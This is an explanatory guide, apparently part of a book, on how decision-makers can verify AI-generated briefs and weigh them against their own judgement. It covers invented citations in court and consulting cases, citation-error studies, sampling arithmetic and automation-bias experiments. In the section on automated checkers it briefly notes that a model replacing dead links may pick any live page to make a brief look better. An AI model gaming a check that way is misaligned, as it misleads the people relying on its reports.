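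| Facts about the clinic | Patient numbers for all 12 months of last year, the lease, staff costs, the bus timetable |
| Most important sources | The lease, and three reports on closures by other hospital groups, all in large cities |
| Left out | Opening four days a week (we didn't ask). The manager's view and patients' complaints (not in the files). A report on a closure that saved no money (received but not cited). |
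| Assumptions | The savings figure assumes that four in five patients move to our other clinics. The brief gives no source for this. |
| Uncertainty | Missed appointments are likely to rise (55% to 80%). Reported rises range from 2% to 15%. Our confidence is low because our clinic is in a small town. |
| Money | We pay the developer a fixed fee, whatever we decide. A property adviser paid for one of the three closure reports. |
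| Checked so far | None of the 40 claims |

Before anyone opens a source, the chief executive can use this page to send the brief back with a question about four-day opening, ask why it doesn't account for the closure that saved no money, and have someone estimate how many patients would really move. But she can't tell whether the brief gives the right end date for the lease until someone checks the source.

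## Verifying the sources behind the advice

Under the hospital group's decision map, the planning analyst is responsible for the claims in the clinic brief, so she opens the sources. Her disclosure page lists what the advice is based on, but nobody has yet checked any of the 40 claims against a document. She can start by splitting the brief into single claims and identifying which ones the closure depends on. She then asks the same five questions about each claim she checks.

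### Splitting the brief and ranking its claims

A single claim is a statement that can be right or wrong on its own. Suppose the brief says, "Closing the clinic would save $540,000 a year with little harm to patients, who can reach the nearest alternative in 20 minutes by bus." A footnote links to the bus timetable. The sentence makes three claims, and the timetable supports only the one about travel time. The analyst lists each claim on its own line, next to the document and page that the brief cites for it. Claims with no citation stay on the list.

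She then asks how wrong each claim would have to be to change the chief executive's decision. Suppose the clinic has 12,000 patients, closing it would save $900,000 a year in rent and staff, and the group loses $150 a year for each patient who goes elsewhere. The brief assumes that four in five patients will move to the group's other clinics. Losing the other 2,400 would cost the group $360,000 a year, so the net saving would be $540,000. If only half moved, the group would lose $900,000 a year, which would cancel out the entire saving.

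The share of patients who move should therefore be among the first claims checked, especially as the brief gives no source for it. The length of the bus journey ranks lower, because the journey would have to be much longer to change the answer, and the year the clinic opened comes last. The chief executive should see this ranking before the checking starts, because she knows best what would change her mind.

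### Five questions about each claim

The analyst confirms that a source exists by opening the document itself. A plausible title or a working link is not enough, because the link may lead to something else.

To check whether the source supports the claim, she reads the passage and the text around it. If the brief states that missed appointments rose by 2% to 15% after closures, she looks for both numbers and any conditions on them, such as the 15% applying only to the first three months.

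*Is it primary and current?* A news article about a report is a secondary source and may overstate the report's findings. A lease is a primary source, but the landlord and the group may have since amended it. Similarly, a higher court may have overturned a real judgment. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recommends checking for this with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision.

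*Is the source independent of the others?* Three reports on clinic closures may all take their figures from one survey. The brief would then cite three reports but have only one piece of evidence. The analyst can usually tell by checking where each report got its data.

The person responsible for the decision redoes the calculation from the original figures, because a brief can take every input correctly from its source and still subtract the wrong one.

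What the analyst does about a failed claim depends on how it failed. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) instructs an automated medical checker to use separate codes for citations that are invented, misrepresented, irrelevant or too vague to find. A vague citation may only need a page number, but an invented one is a reason to distrust the rest of the brief. An unsupported claim may still be true, so the analyst can look for another source before striking it out. If she finds none and the claim could change the answer, the matter goes to the head of planning, as set out in the map.

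### Citations added after the text

A system can produce a citation in several ways, and a reader can't tell from the footnote which one it used. It may find a document first and have the language model write from a passage in it. It may write the answer first and then search for a document that matches each sentence. The model may also write a reference from patterns in its training data, without any document, which can result in an invented title attributed to a plausible author.

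If the AI searched for a source after writing a claim, the claim came from somewhere else, perhaps the training data or a hint in the request. This makes no difference for the end date of a lease, because the lease settles the date either way. It matters more for a claim such as "patients adapt quickly when a clinic closes", because a search for documents that match the claim will tend to miss those that contradict it. The cited source may then support the claim but be unrepresentative of the evidence as a whole.

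The search log can help show whether the AI looked for sources to support a sentence it had already written, because the search terms may repeat that sentence. If an important claim may have been sourced this way, the analyst should run her own neutral search, such as "effects of clinic closures on patients", and read the sources the brief left out.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides indirect evidence about where AI systems get their citations. The researchers tested web addresses that AI systems had cited and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Four OpenAI models produced roughly 110 dead addresses between them, and the archive had no copy of any, as one would expect if the models were writing addresses without taking them from search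 results. For OpenAI's deep research agent, which searches in many steps and writes a long report, 65% of the dead addresses did have an archived copy, so the agent had probably found real pages that later went offline. The researchers could not see inside the systems to confirm either explanation.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework. Under this framework, an IT system automatically penalises welfare recipients who do not meet requirements such as looking for work. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to SightsIn Plus. The review was published on 4 July 2025, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI 'made up citations' in report*.

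Christopher Rudge, a researcher in welfare law at the University of Sydney, read the report and found that it cited academic work that did not exist and misquoted a Federal Court judgment. The department heard of his concerns through a journalist. In emails that DEWR later released, a deputy secretary called the allegations serious and asked Deloitte for a response by the end of the day. On 27 August the department passed on a further query from the *Australian Financial Review* about the report's citations of court cases.

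On 3 October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that the work had used a set of tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. BusinessNow points out that the original had not mentioned this. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee. Paoli (2025), writing in *Fortune*, reports that the errors included an invented quotation from the judgment. The page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that the department replaced the report again in February 2026 with further corrections.

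According to CFO Dive, Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were incorrect, and the department maintained that the substance of the review still stood. That may be true of findings that came from examining the IT system, because they did not depend on the footnotes, but it is harder to accept for any point of law that relied on the invented quotation. Readers of the July version also could not tell which findings were reliable without checking them.

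Deloitte could have caught the errors before publication by checking its references, and the department could have done so by checking a few before it accepted the report. It takes a few minutes to search for a cited paper and find that it doesn't exist. If Deloitte had told the department at the start that it was using GPT-4o, someone might have checked, but the disclosure would not have shown which references were wrong.

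### The Ayinde ruling

The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) deals with two cases in which English lawyers presented invented law to a court. In the Ayinde case, a man was suing a London council for not housing him while it reviewed its decision that he had no priority need. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five judgments that did not exist. One was *El Gendi v Camden*, numbered [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin). The number is real but belongs to a case about a charity's business rates, so software that checked only whether the number existed would have accepted the citation. She also wrote that the law required the council to provide housing during the review, when the statute only allows it to.

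The council's solicitor wrote in February 2025 that he could not find the cases. The law centre that had hired the barrister asked her for copies several times but never received any. She then drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". The law centre's solicitor had a colleague change "I" to "we" and send it. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

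Nobody established where the five cases came from. The barrister denied using AI. The High Court thought that either she had cited the cases knowing they were false, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Either would be contempt of court, but the court decided not to start proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were unanswered questions about her supervision. It referred her and the solicitor to their regulators. The law centre had never checked the citations of barristers it hired, because it had not occurred to the staff that a barrister would cite a case that didn't exist. The centre now checks every citation.

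The other case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, was a claim for £89.4 million. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge dealing with the application. Many of the real cases did not contain the quotations attributed to them or did not support the point they were cited for. The client had done the research, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

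The High Court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using it. The duty also applies to a lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research, just as it would if a trainee had done the work. The ruling doesn't bind hospital executives, but its reasoning applies well to them. A chief executive who presents the clinic brief to her board is responsible for its contents, even though the planning staff produced it.

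A database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 2,184 such cases worldwide on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. Hicks reports that more than 800 of them involve licensed lawyers, though most involve people representing themselves. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) counts 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025.

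Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 entries by 28 October, including suspected and disputed ones. Lee attributes 18% of them to lawyers or law firms. In November the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases from 2026 in published judgments from England and Wales, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The bureau also counted undisclosed AI use and other problems, so its figure isn't directly comparable with Lee's.

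None of these counts gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI and were correct. The counts also leave out errors that no judge noticed, and part of the increase may come from judges checking more closely.

### How often citations fail

To estimate how many of the 40 claims might be wrong, the analyst needs studies that checked a known number of AI answers. Some of these studies count sources that don't exist, and others count real sources that don't support the claim they are cited for.

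Rao and colleagues tested about 23,000 web addresses from ten systems made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to see how many were invented. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% were dead and had no archived copy, which the researchers took to mean that the page had never existed. This method also counts real pages that went offline without being archived. The rate was 10.7% for the two deep research agents and 4.8% for the eight models that simply searched the web, but most of that gap comes from Google's agent, which had a rate of 13.3%, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's. Google's agent also cited the most addresses, about 113 per question, so a long list of links does not indicate quality.

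In a larger test with newer models, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions that experts had written in 32 fields. About 8% of the 168,021 web addresses they gave were dead, either invented or out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate in health care and medicine was 17.4%.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that ten models invented between 11.4% and 56.8% of the academic references they generated. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that papers added to four large research archives in 2025 contained about 147,000 invented references, assuming the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year.

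Researchers began to measure whether chatbots' citations supported their claims soon after chatbots gained web search. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu and colleagues had people judge answers from four generative search engines, including Bing Chat. On average, the citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The systems have changed so much since that these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

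In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a tool called SourceCheckup to check whether the sources that models cite support their statements. They used it on five models' answers to 1,200 medical questions, which contained more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Even for GPT-4 with web search, about 30% of statements were not supported by their sources, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

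The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC studied how AI assistants answer questions about the news. For their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31% (EBU, 2025). Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three were below 25%, according to the full report. On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in this one, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

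Tools that search a specialist library also make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools of this kind gave false information in 17% to 33% of cases. Legal Reader describes an analysis of 3,609 AI errors in American court filings, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. Checking only whether the cases existed would have missed nearly half of these errors.

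These percentages are not comparable, since some count links, some count statements and some count whole answers. None of the studies tested a brief for an executive, and the models they tested are older than the best ones now on sale. The hospital group can get a more useful figure by recording the results of its own checks. Until it has one, 5% of claims seems a fairly optimistic assumption.

### Which of the 40 claims to check

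If each claim in the brief has a 5% chance of being unsupported, and errors are independent, the chance that all 40 claims are supported is 0.95^40, or about 13%. The brief therefore has an 87% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and the average number is two.

Suppose exactly two of the 40 claims in the advice are bad, and the analyst checks ten at random. The chance that she misses both is 30/40 × 29/39, or about 56%, so she has about a 44% chance of finding at least one and about a 6% chance of finding both. For a 90% chance of finding at least one, she would have to check 27 claims, which would take four and a half hours at ten minutes each.

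Finding no errors in ten random checks would also be weak evidence that the brief is sound. If six of the 40 claims were unsupported, she would still find nothing wrong about 15% of the time. Random checks are much better at detecting a brief with many unsupported claims. If 12 of the 40 were unsupported, close to the rate for GPT-4 with web search in the medical study, ten checks would find at least one 98% of the time.

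Random selection also gives an important claim, such as the savings, the same one in four chance of being checked as a minor one, such as the year the clinic opened. The analyst should therefore check every claim that could change the decision. The clinic brief might contain eight of these: the patient numbers, the end date of the lease, the rent, the staff costs, the income per patient, the share of patients who would move, the rise in missed appointments and the bus journey. Checking them takes 80 minutes. At a 5% error rate, there is about a one in three chance that at least one of the eight is unsupported.

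She can then check a random ten of the other 32, mainly to see whether careless errors are common in the brief. If two or more of the ten fail, she should probably check everything or send the brief back. Someone should set that limit beforehand, because an analyst with a deadline will be tempted to explain the failures away.

Errors may not be independent. Suppose the 40 claims came from ten documents, four from each, and each document had a 5% chance of being wrong for all four claims. The brief would still contain two bad claims on average, but the chance of at least one would fall from 87% to 40%. If one document was wrong, ten random checks would find at least one of its four bad claims 70% of the time. In this situation, it makes sense to begin with the document that supports the most claims. However, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found invented references spread thinly over many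 papers. If briefs are similar, most of them will contain an error or two.

### Automated checkers

Software can take over some of this work, most easily the check that a source exists. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests each web address and looks for an archived copy, and let the models correct their own answers. Dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, largely because websites blocked it or required payment. The tool also needs a capable model. The much smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected. For American law, the non-profit Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers a service that checks citations against a collection of more than 18 million.

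A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. A model that has to replace a dead link may choose any live page on the same subject, which would make the brief look better without improving it.

Checking for support is harder, because the software has to compare the meaning of two texts. In the SourceCheckup study, GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time on whether a source was relevant to a statement. Suppose a checker were right 88% of the time on both good and bad claims, which the study doesn't guarantee. In a brief with two bad claims, it would miss at least one 23% of the time. It would also flag four or five good claims by mistake. The analyst could look at the six or so flagged claims in about an hour. This would save time, but a 12% chance of missing a bad claim is too high for the eight claims that decide the matter, so she should read the sources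 for those herself.

The checker also has to work from the source. If it relies on what the model learned in training, it may repeat the error it is supposed to catch. For example, in *Mata v Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, the court ordered a lawyer to produce judgments that nobody could find. As the High Court recounts in *Ayinde*, he asked ChatGPT, which had generated the citations, to summarise the cases, and he gave the court the results. The New York judge described the legal analysis as "gibberish".

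Asking the same model again gives some information about whether a citation is real. *GhostCite* (2026) ran 13 models repeatedly and scored how consistently each produced the same citations. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for real citations and 0.04 for invented ones, so a reference that never reappears is suspect. But real references often fail to reappear too, and some models repeat invented ones more often than GPT-5 does; DeepSeek scored 0.23 for invented citations. A reference that reappears every time could still be false. In the test on questions to British prime ministers, eight versions of one model likewise agreed on answers that human coders rejected.

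A model from another company is less likely to repeat an error exactly, although companies train their models on much of the same text. Instructions to the model are a weak safeguard. A British tax tribunal suggested, among other precautions, asking the tool not to answer if it was unsure. The High Court did not think this materially reduced the risk and wanted people to check the output against an authoritative source.

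Even a good checker can miss what the brief leaves out if it receives only the passage that the brief quotes. It will confirm that missed appointments rose by 2% but miss the note on the next page that half of the clinics sent no figures. The checker should have the whole document, and it should show the analyst the passage next to the claim so that she can decide whether the passage supports it.

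### Whether checking cancels the time saved

People who use AI to save time may object that checking uses up the time saved. Fully checking the clinic brief takes nearly seven hours. If the analyst could have written the brief herself in six, using AI took the group longer. If she would have needed 15 hours, and prompting the system took her one, the group still saves about seven. Evidence from real workplaces is limited because researchers have mostly measured how often citations fail rather than how long they take to check.

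The comparison should also include what a person learns by writing. An analyst who writes a brief reads most of the sources as she works, which does part of the checking. She still makes mistakes, so a careful organisation would check her important claims too. It is unfair to count checking against the AI if the organisation would have done it anyway.

Checking only the eight decisive claims and ten random ones takes three hours, so even on the six-hour brief the analyst would save two hours, before any corrections. She can also make each check quicker. The same British tribunal recommended asking the tool to cite specific paragraphs, so that a reader can easily check whether they support the argument. If the brief had to give a page number and a short quotation for every claim, and each check then took three minutes, checking all 40 claims would take two hours. A quotation can be invented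 too, but the analyst will discover that as soon as she opens the page.

The stakes matter as much as the time a check takes. If the group would lose $100,000 by acting on the wrong lease date, and there is a 5% chance that the date is wrong, the expected loss is $5,000, far more than the cost of ten minutes of an analyst's time. There is no such reason to check the year the clinic opened, and for a low-stakes brief, such as background for an informal meeting, it may be reasonable to check almost nothing.

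Skipping the check often passes the work to someone else. In South Korea, where courts have also received invented precedents, a judge told Korea JoongAng Daily (*No precedent for this*) that judges could once trust the contents of a brief but now have to check first whether a precedent is real. In the Ayinde case, the council's solicitor searched for the five cases and then instructed a barrister to help. The person who produces a document can usually check it with less effort than its readers can, because she has the search log and only has to check once.

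In the clinic's case, suppose the analyst spends her three hours and finds that the lease date, the rent and the patient numbers are right. She also finds that two of the three reports on closures use the same data, and that the 15% rise in missed appointments covers only the first three months. She finds no document supporting the assumption that four in five patients will move, so she sends that claim to the head of planning.

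## Weighing the advice against one's own judgement

The chief executive now has a brief that recommends closing the clinic, along with the analyst's notes on its claims. Even after the facts are checked, she has to decide how far to trust the recommendation when it conflicts with her own view. She could give up a well-founded view because the brief is confidently worded, or dismiss good advice because she disagrees with it.

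### From a first view to a decision

The following procedure guards against both mistakes:

1. Write down a provisional view, how sure you are of it, and what would change it.
2. Read the advice.
3. List the points on which the advice and your note disagree.
4. Look for evidence on those points, starting with the ones that could change the decision.
5. Listen to a person who disagrees with the way you are now leaning.
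6. Decide.

The chief executive should write her note when she frames the question, before anyone runs the AI system. The disclosure page and the ranked list of claims both give clues to the brief's conclusion, so reading them first would influence her view. Three lines are enough: "I'm about 65% sure we should keep it open. I expect half the patients to leave us. I would close it if that saved $300,000 a year after lost income."

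"I don't know" is also a legitimate provisional view, and it may be harder to admit after seeing the AI's advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, a 2026 paper, reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is rewarded.

She can compare the note with the brief to see which disagreement matters most. By the brief's other figures, saving $300,000 requires two in three patients to move. She expected half to move, which would save nothing, while the brief's figure was four in five. If the note and the brief also differ by five minutes on the bus journey, she can ignore that difference.

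### What a disagreement is worth

For a yes-or-no question, the executive can calculate how much a disagreement with the AI should worry her. Suppose yes and no are equally likely before anyone looks into the matter, and she is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, whichever answer is correct. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning she is no more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong than when it is right. The table shows the expected results of 100 such decisions, and the results if the AI is right only 60% of the time.

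| Out of 100 decisions | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 48 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 12 |
| Only the executive right | 8 | 32 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |
| AI's share of disagreements | 18 of 26 (69%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| Correct when they agree | 72 of 74 (97%) | 48 of 56 (86%) |

If *p* is the executive's accuracy and *q* the AI's, the AI is right in *q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)] of their disagreements. When she disagrees with the better AI, she has good reason to doubt herself, although she would still be right nearly a third of the time. She should usually keep her view if she disagrees with the weaker AI. Both systems might write equally fluent briefs, so she can't tell from the text which one she is reading.

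The prior odds matter too. Suppose only one closure in five of this kind works out well, so the prior odds of success are one to four. The better AI predicts that this one will work out, and the executive predicts that it won't. The AI's prediction multiplies the odds by nine, because it is nine times as likely to predict success for a closure that works out as for one that doesn't. Her prediction divides them by four. The resulting odds are 9 to 16, so the AI has a 36% chance of being right.

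The table also shows how accurate further evidence must be to improve her decisions. If the executive always followed the better AI, she would be right 90 times in 100. If she tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, she would be right 85 times. To do better than the AI alone, she has to settle more than 18 of the 26 disagreements correctly. If further evidence let her settle 85% of them correctly, she would be right about 94 times in 100.

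This chief executive has probably never closed a clinic, so nobody knows how often she is right about closing them. For a single decision like hers, the calculation is mainly useful as a warning against assuming that an AI system's general accuracy applies to that decision.

### What changes when she reads the AI first

Suppose the executive reads the AI's answer first and, half the time, adopts it without forming a view of her own. Her chance of being wrong falls from 20% to 10% when the AI is right, but rises to 60% when the AI is wrong. Her errors now depend on the AI's errors, so the figures in the table no longer hold.

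She would disagree with the better AI 13 times instead of 26, and would contradict four of its ten mistakes instead of eight. Agreement would also be weaker evidence that an answer was right. With the weaker AI, the answers they agreed on would be right 69% of the time instead of 86%. In practice she would probably defer to the AI where she felt least sure and keep disagreeing where she felt strongly, which would also change how often the AI was right when they disagreed.

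People's errors do shift in this way. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles that have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

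In the first of three experiments, 359 people worked on puzzles, some with the option of consulting a chatbot. Those without the chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. Those who could use it got 71% right when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Their confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. So an executive's greater confidence after reading a brief isn't evidence that the brief is right.

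The pattern held under time pressure. In the second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Those who used the chatbot at least twice answered correctly 71% of the time when it was right and 12% of the time when it was wrong. The nurse with 72 seconds per letter works under similar pressure, though she knows far more about her task than these participants knew about theirs.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from handing over a limited task while still reasoning about the problem, as someone does with a calculator. But following the chatbot was partly reasonable, since participants had little reason to expect that someone had made it fail on purpose. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. Seven short puzzles are too little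 evidence for their broader claim, which Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents to managers, that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do.

In the third experiment, participants overrode 42% of the wrong answers when they earned money for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right, compared with 20% without the money and feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, so they hadn't just become suspicious of everything. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

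Even if she writes her view first, she and the AI may still make the same error because they share a bias. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models expected recent trends in share prices to continue, although individual shares' returns tend to reverse. People make the same mistake, according to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, a summary of a talk by Green. Better instructions, including a warning about the bias, reduced it by at most a third. The models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer ones may behave differently.

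Agreement is less reassuring when both sides tend to make the same errors. If the executive and the better AI were both wrong in six decisions out of 100 instead of two, with their individual accuracy unchanged, the answers they agreed on would be right 93% of the time instead of 97%. At the clinic, both might lean towards closure because they started from the board's savings target.

### Does judging first help?

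Making people judge before they see the AI's answer has some experimental support, though less than its reputation suggests. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think. They either decided first and could then revise, clicked to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it.

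When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion from the start followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the three slower designs combined. People in the slower designs also found the right ingredient more often (27% compared with 8%), but people who had no AI did best on the same questions, at 49%. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the study doesn't show that judging first works better than waiting. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, the slower designs brought no improvement over showing the suggestion from the start.

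A recent medical experiment gives less reason for optimism. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others listened, gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could then revise theirs. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its actual reliability was 90% in the first block of ten sounds, then 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three blocks.

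Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so 58% accuracy means that participants accepted 42% of those answers. Only 12.5% reported the AI's decline without a prompt, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes in the system. Participants who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer were no more accurate overall. In the last block, they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

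Those who judged first could still hear a murmur. Their initial answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, but they abandoned many of the correct ones after seeing the AI's answers.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain their conflicting results. In the meal study, people saw which ingredients the AI had recognised, so they could notice that it had missed the bread. The heart study's AI gave only a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal". A doctor who disagreed could replay the recording but couldn't examine the AI's reasoning, so she mostly had to choose between her own judgement and the AI's verdict.

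The stated accuracy may also have persuaded the doctors to defer. If a doctor were right 80% of the time and the AI really were 96% accurate, the AI would be right in 86% of their disagreements, and deferring would usually be sensible. Having doctors write down their own answer before seeing the AI's can't correct a false accuracy figure.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest another explanation, that doctors may have come to doubt themselves because the AI repeatedly contradicted them. Among those who judged first, confidence in their own answers fell faster than trust in the AI, even though their unaided accuracy held steady. By the last block, the AI had been wrong about ten of the 30 sounds. Whenever a doctor had judged one of these correctly, the AI contradicted her, and she received no feedback showing that she had been right.

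The gap in the last block also needs caution because it amounts to about one heart sound per person, in two groups of 24. In that block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction, and the blocks always came in the same order. The experiment is reasonable evidence that judging first offers little protection by itself, but weak evidence that it does harm.

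Clinicians working with a more reliable AI did about equally well whether they saw its opinion first or second. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources such as medical databases, 82% when they then saw the AI's opinion, and 85% when they saw it from the start. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a modest difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who saw it second.

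The AI alone averaged 87%, so moving towards its answer usually helped. The trial therefore doesn't show which order is safer when the AI fails, which is probably when the order matters most.

The study did find a problem that a procedure for executives should avoid. Doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of cases when the doctor had gone first, and in 3% when the AI had. The AI's second opinion was therefore not fully independent, even though it had been instructed to disregard the doctor's answers. The chief executive should keep her provisional view out of the request for the brief, and the analyst should start a new session with no earlier messages that reveal it.

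None of these experiments tested the full procedure. Participants in the heart and meal studies had no way to look up the disputed point elsewhere, whereas the chief executive can order a survey or call another hospital group. Her note is useful mainly because it shows her where to look. If she only compares the two answers and chooses the one that sounds more authoritative, she is in much the same position as the doctors with the heart sounds. Schlicker and colleagues add that judging first takes extra time but may help doctors keep their skills, which would address one of Bainbridge's worries about automation.

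### Rejecting good advice

An executive who has read about automation bias may overcorrect and reject good advice. In the first block of the heart study, participants scored 81% with an AI that was right 90% of the time. They would have done better by accepting every answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across many experiments. In the first puzzle experiment, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 7% of its right answers. They accepted wrong answers at a much higher rate, but a good system gives far more right answers than wrong ones, so even a low rejection rate can cause many errors.

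For example, suppose an AI is right 95 times in 100. A reviewer who rejects 7% of its right answers spoils between six and seven of them. Even if she corrects all five of its mistakes, she makes the results slightly worse.

Measures against over-reliance can also make people do worse when the AI is right. In the meal study, people in the slower designs did much better when the AI chose the wrong ingredient, yet they found the right ingredient about as often overall. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the published averages imply that these people did somewhat worse when it was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. These figures are estimates, and the gap may be due to chance. Still, being generally suspicious of AI clearly does not replace finding out which answers are wrong.

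Buying a more accurate system may not solve the problem. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua studied the effects of improving AI assistance in a field experiment with recruiters. The HBS AI Institute concludes from it that the joint performance of people and AI may not rise in step with the AI's accuracy, because people's effort also matters.

The chief executive might reject good advice because of a single error, concluding that the whole brief is unreliable because the four-in-five assumption has no source. The missing source is a fair reason to check more of the brief's claims, but not to doubt the rent, which the analyst has compared with the lease. She wrote in her note that a saving of $300,000 would persuade her, so if good evidence later shows such a saving, she has to either accept it or explain why her condition has changed. She may have a good reason, such as a new housing estate near the clinic.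 Without the note, she could raise the threshold without noticing.

### Hearing a human dissenter

The best-known evidence for consulting people comes from an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) reported it in the *Harvard Business Review* as *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*. Participants forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia one month ahead. Çelebi (2025) describes the method in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. All participants saw a recent price chart and made a private forecast. They were then randomly assigned either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone, after which everyone forecast again.

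The ChatGPT group raised its forecasts by an average of $5.11, while the discussion group lowered its forecasts by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts proved less accurate than its original ones, while the discussion group's proved more accurate. People who had used ChatGPT also became more likely to forecast a price with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence. Everyone had recorded a forecast before taking advice, so judging first again failed to protect people from bad advice.

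The result modestly supports talking to colleagues. Everyone forecast Nvidia's share price over the same month, so the outcome depended heavily on how that price happened to move. If it had risen sharply, the more optimistic group might have been more accurate. The version of ChatGPT used also had no live market data. Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend combining AI with discussion, but no group in their experiment did both.

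The researchers offer several explanations for the difference. ChatGPT may have extrapolated from the past rise in Nvidia's price, as models did in the study by Chen and colleagues, and its detailed answers may have impressed the executives. In the groups, people may have moderated their forecasts to avoid looking naive. Such moderation would help when the crowd is too excited, but it could also silence someone with an unusual but correct view.

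When the executive already has a list of disagreements, a dissenter is more useful than a general discussion because the dissenter can concentrate on them. The dissenter should argue against the option she currently favours, whether or not the AI also favours it. To keep the judgements separate, the dissenter should write down a view before hearing hers. A dissenter who consulted the same AI system to prepare should say so, since their agreement with the brief would add little.

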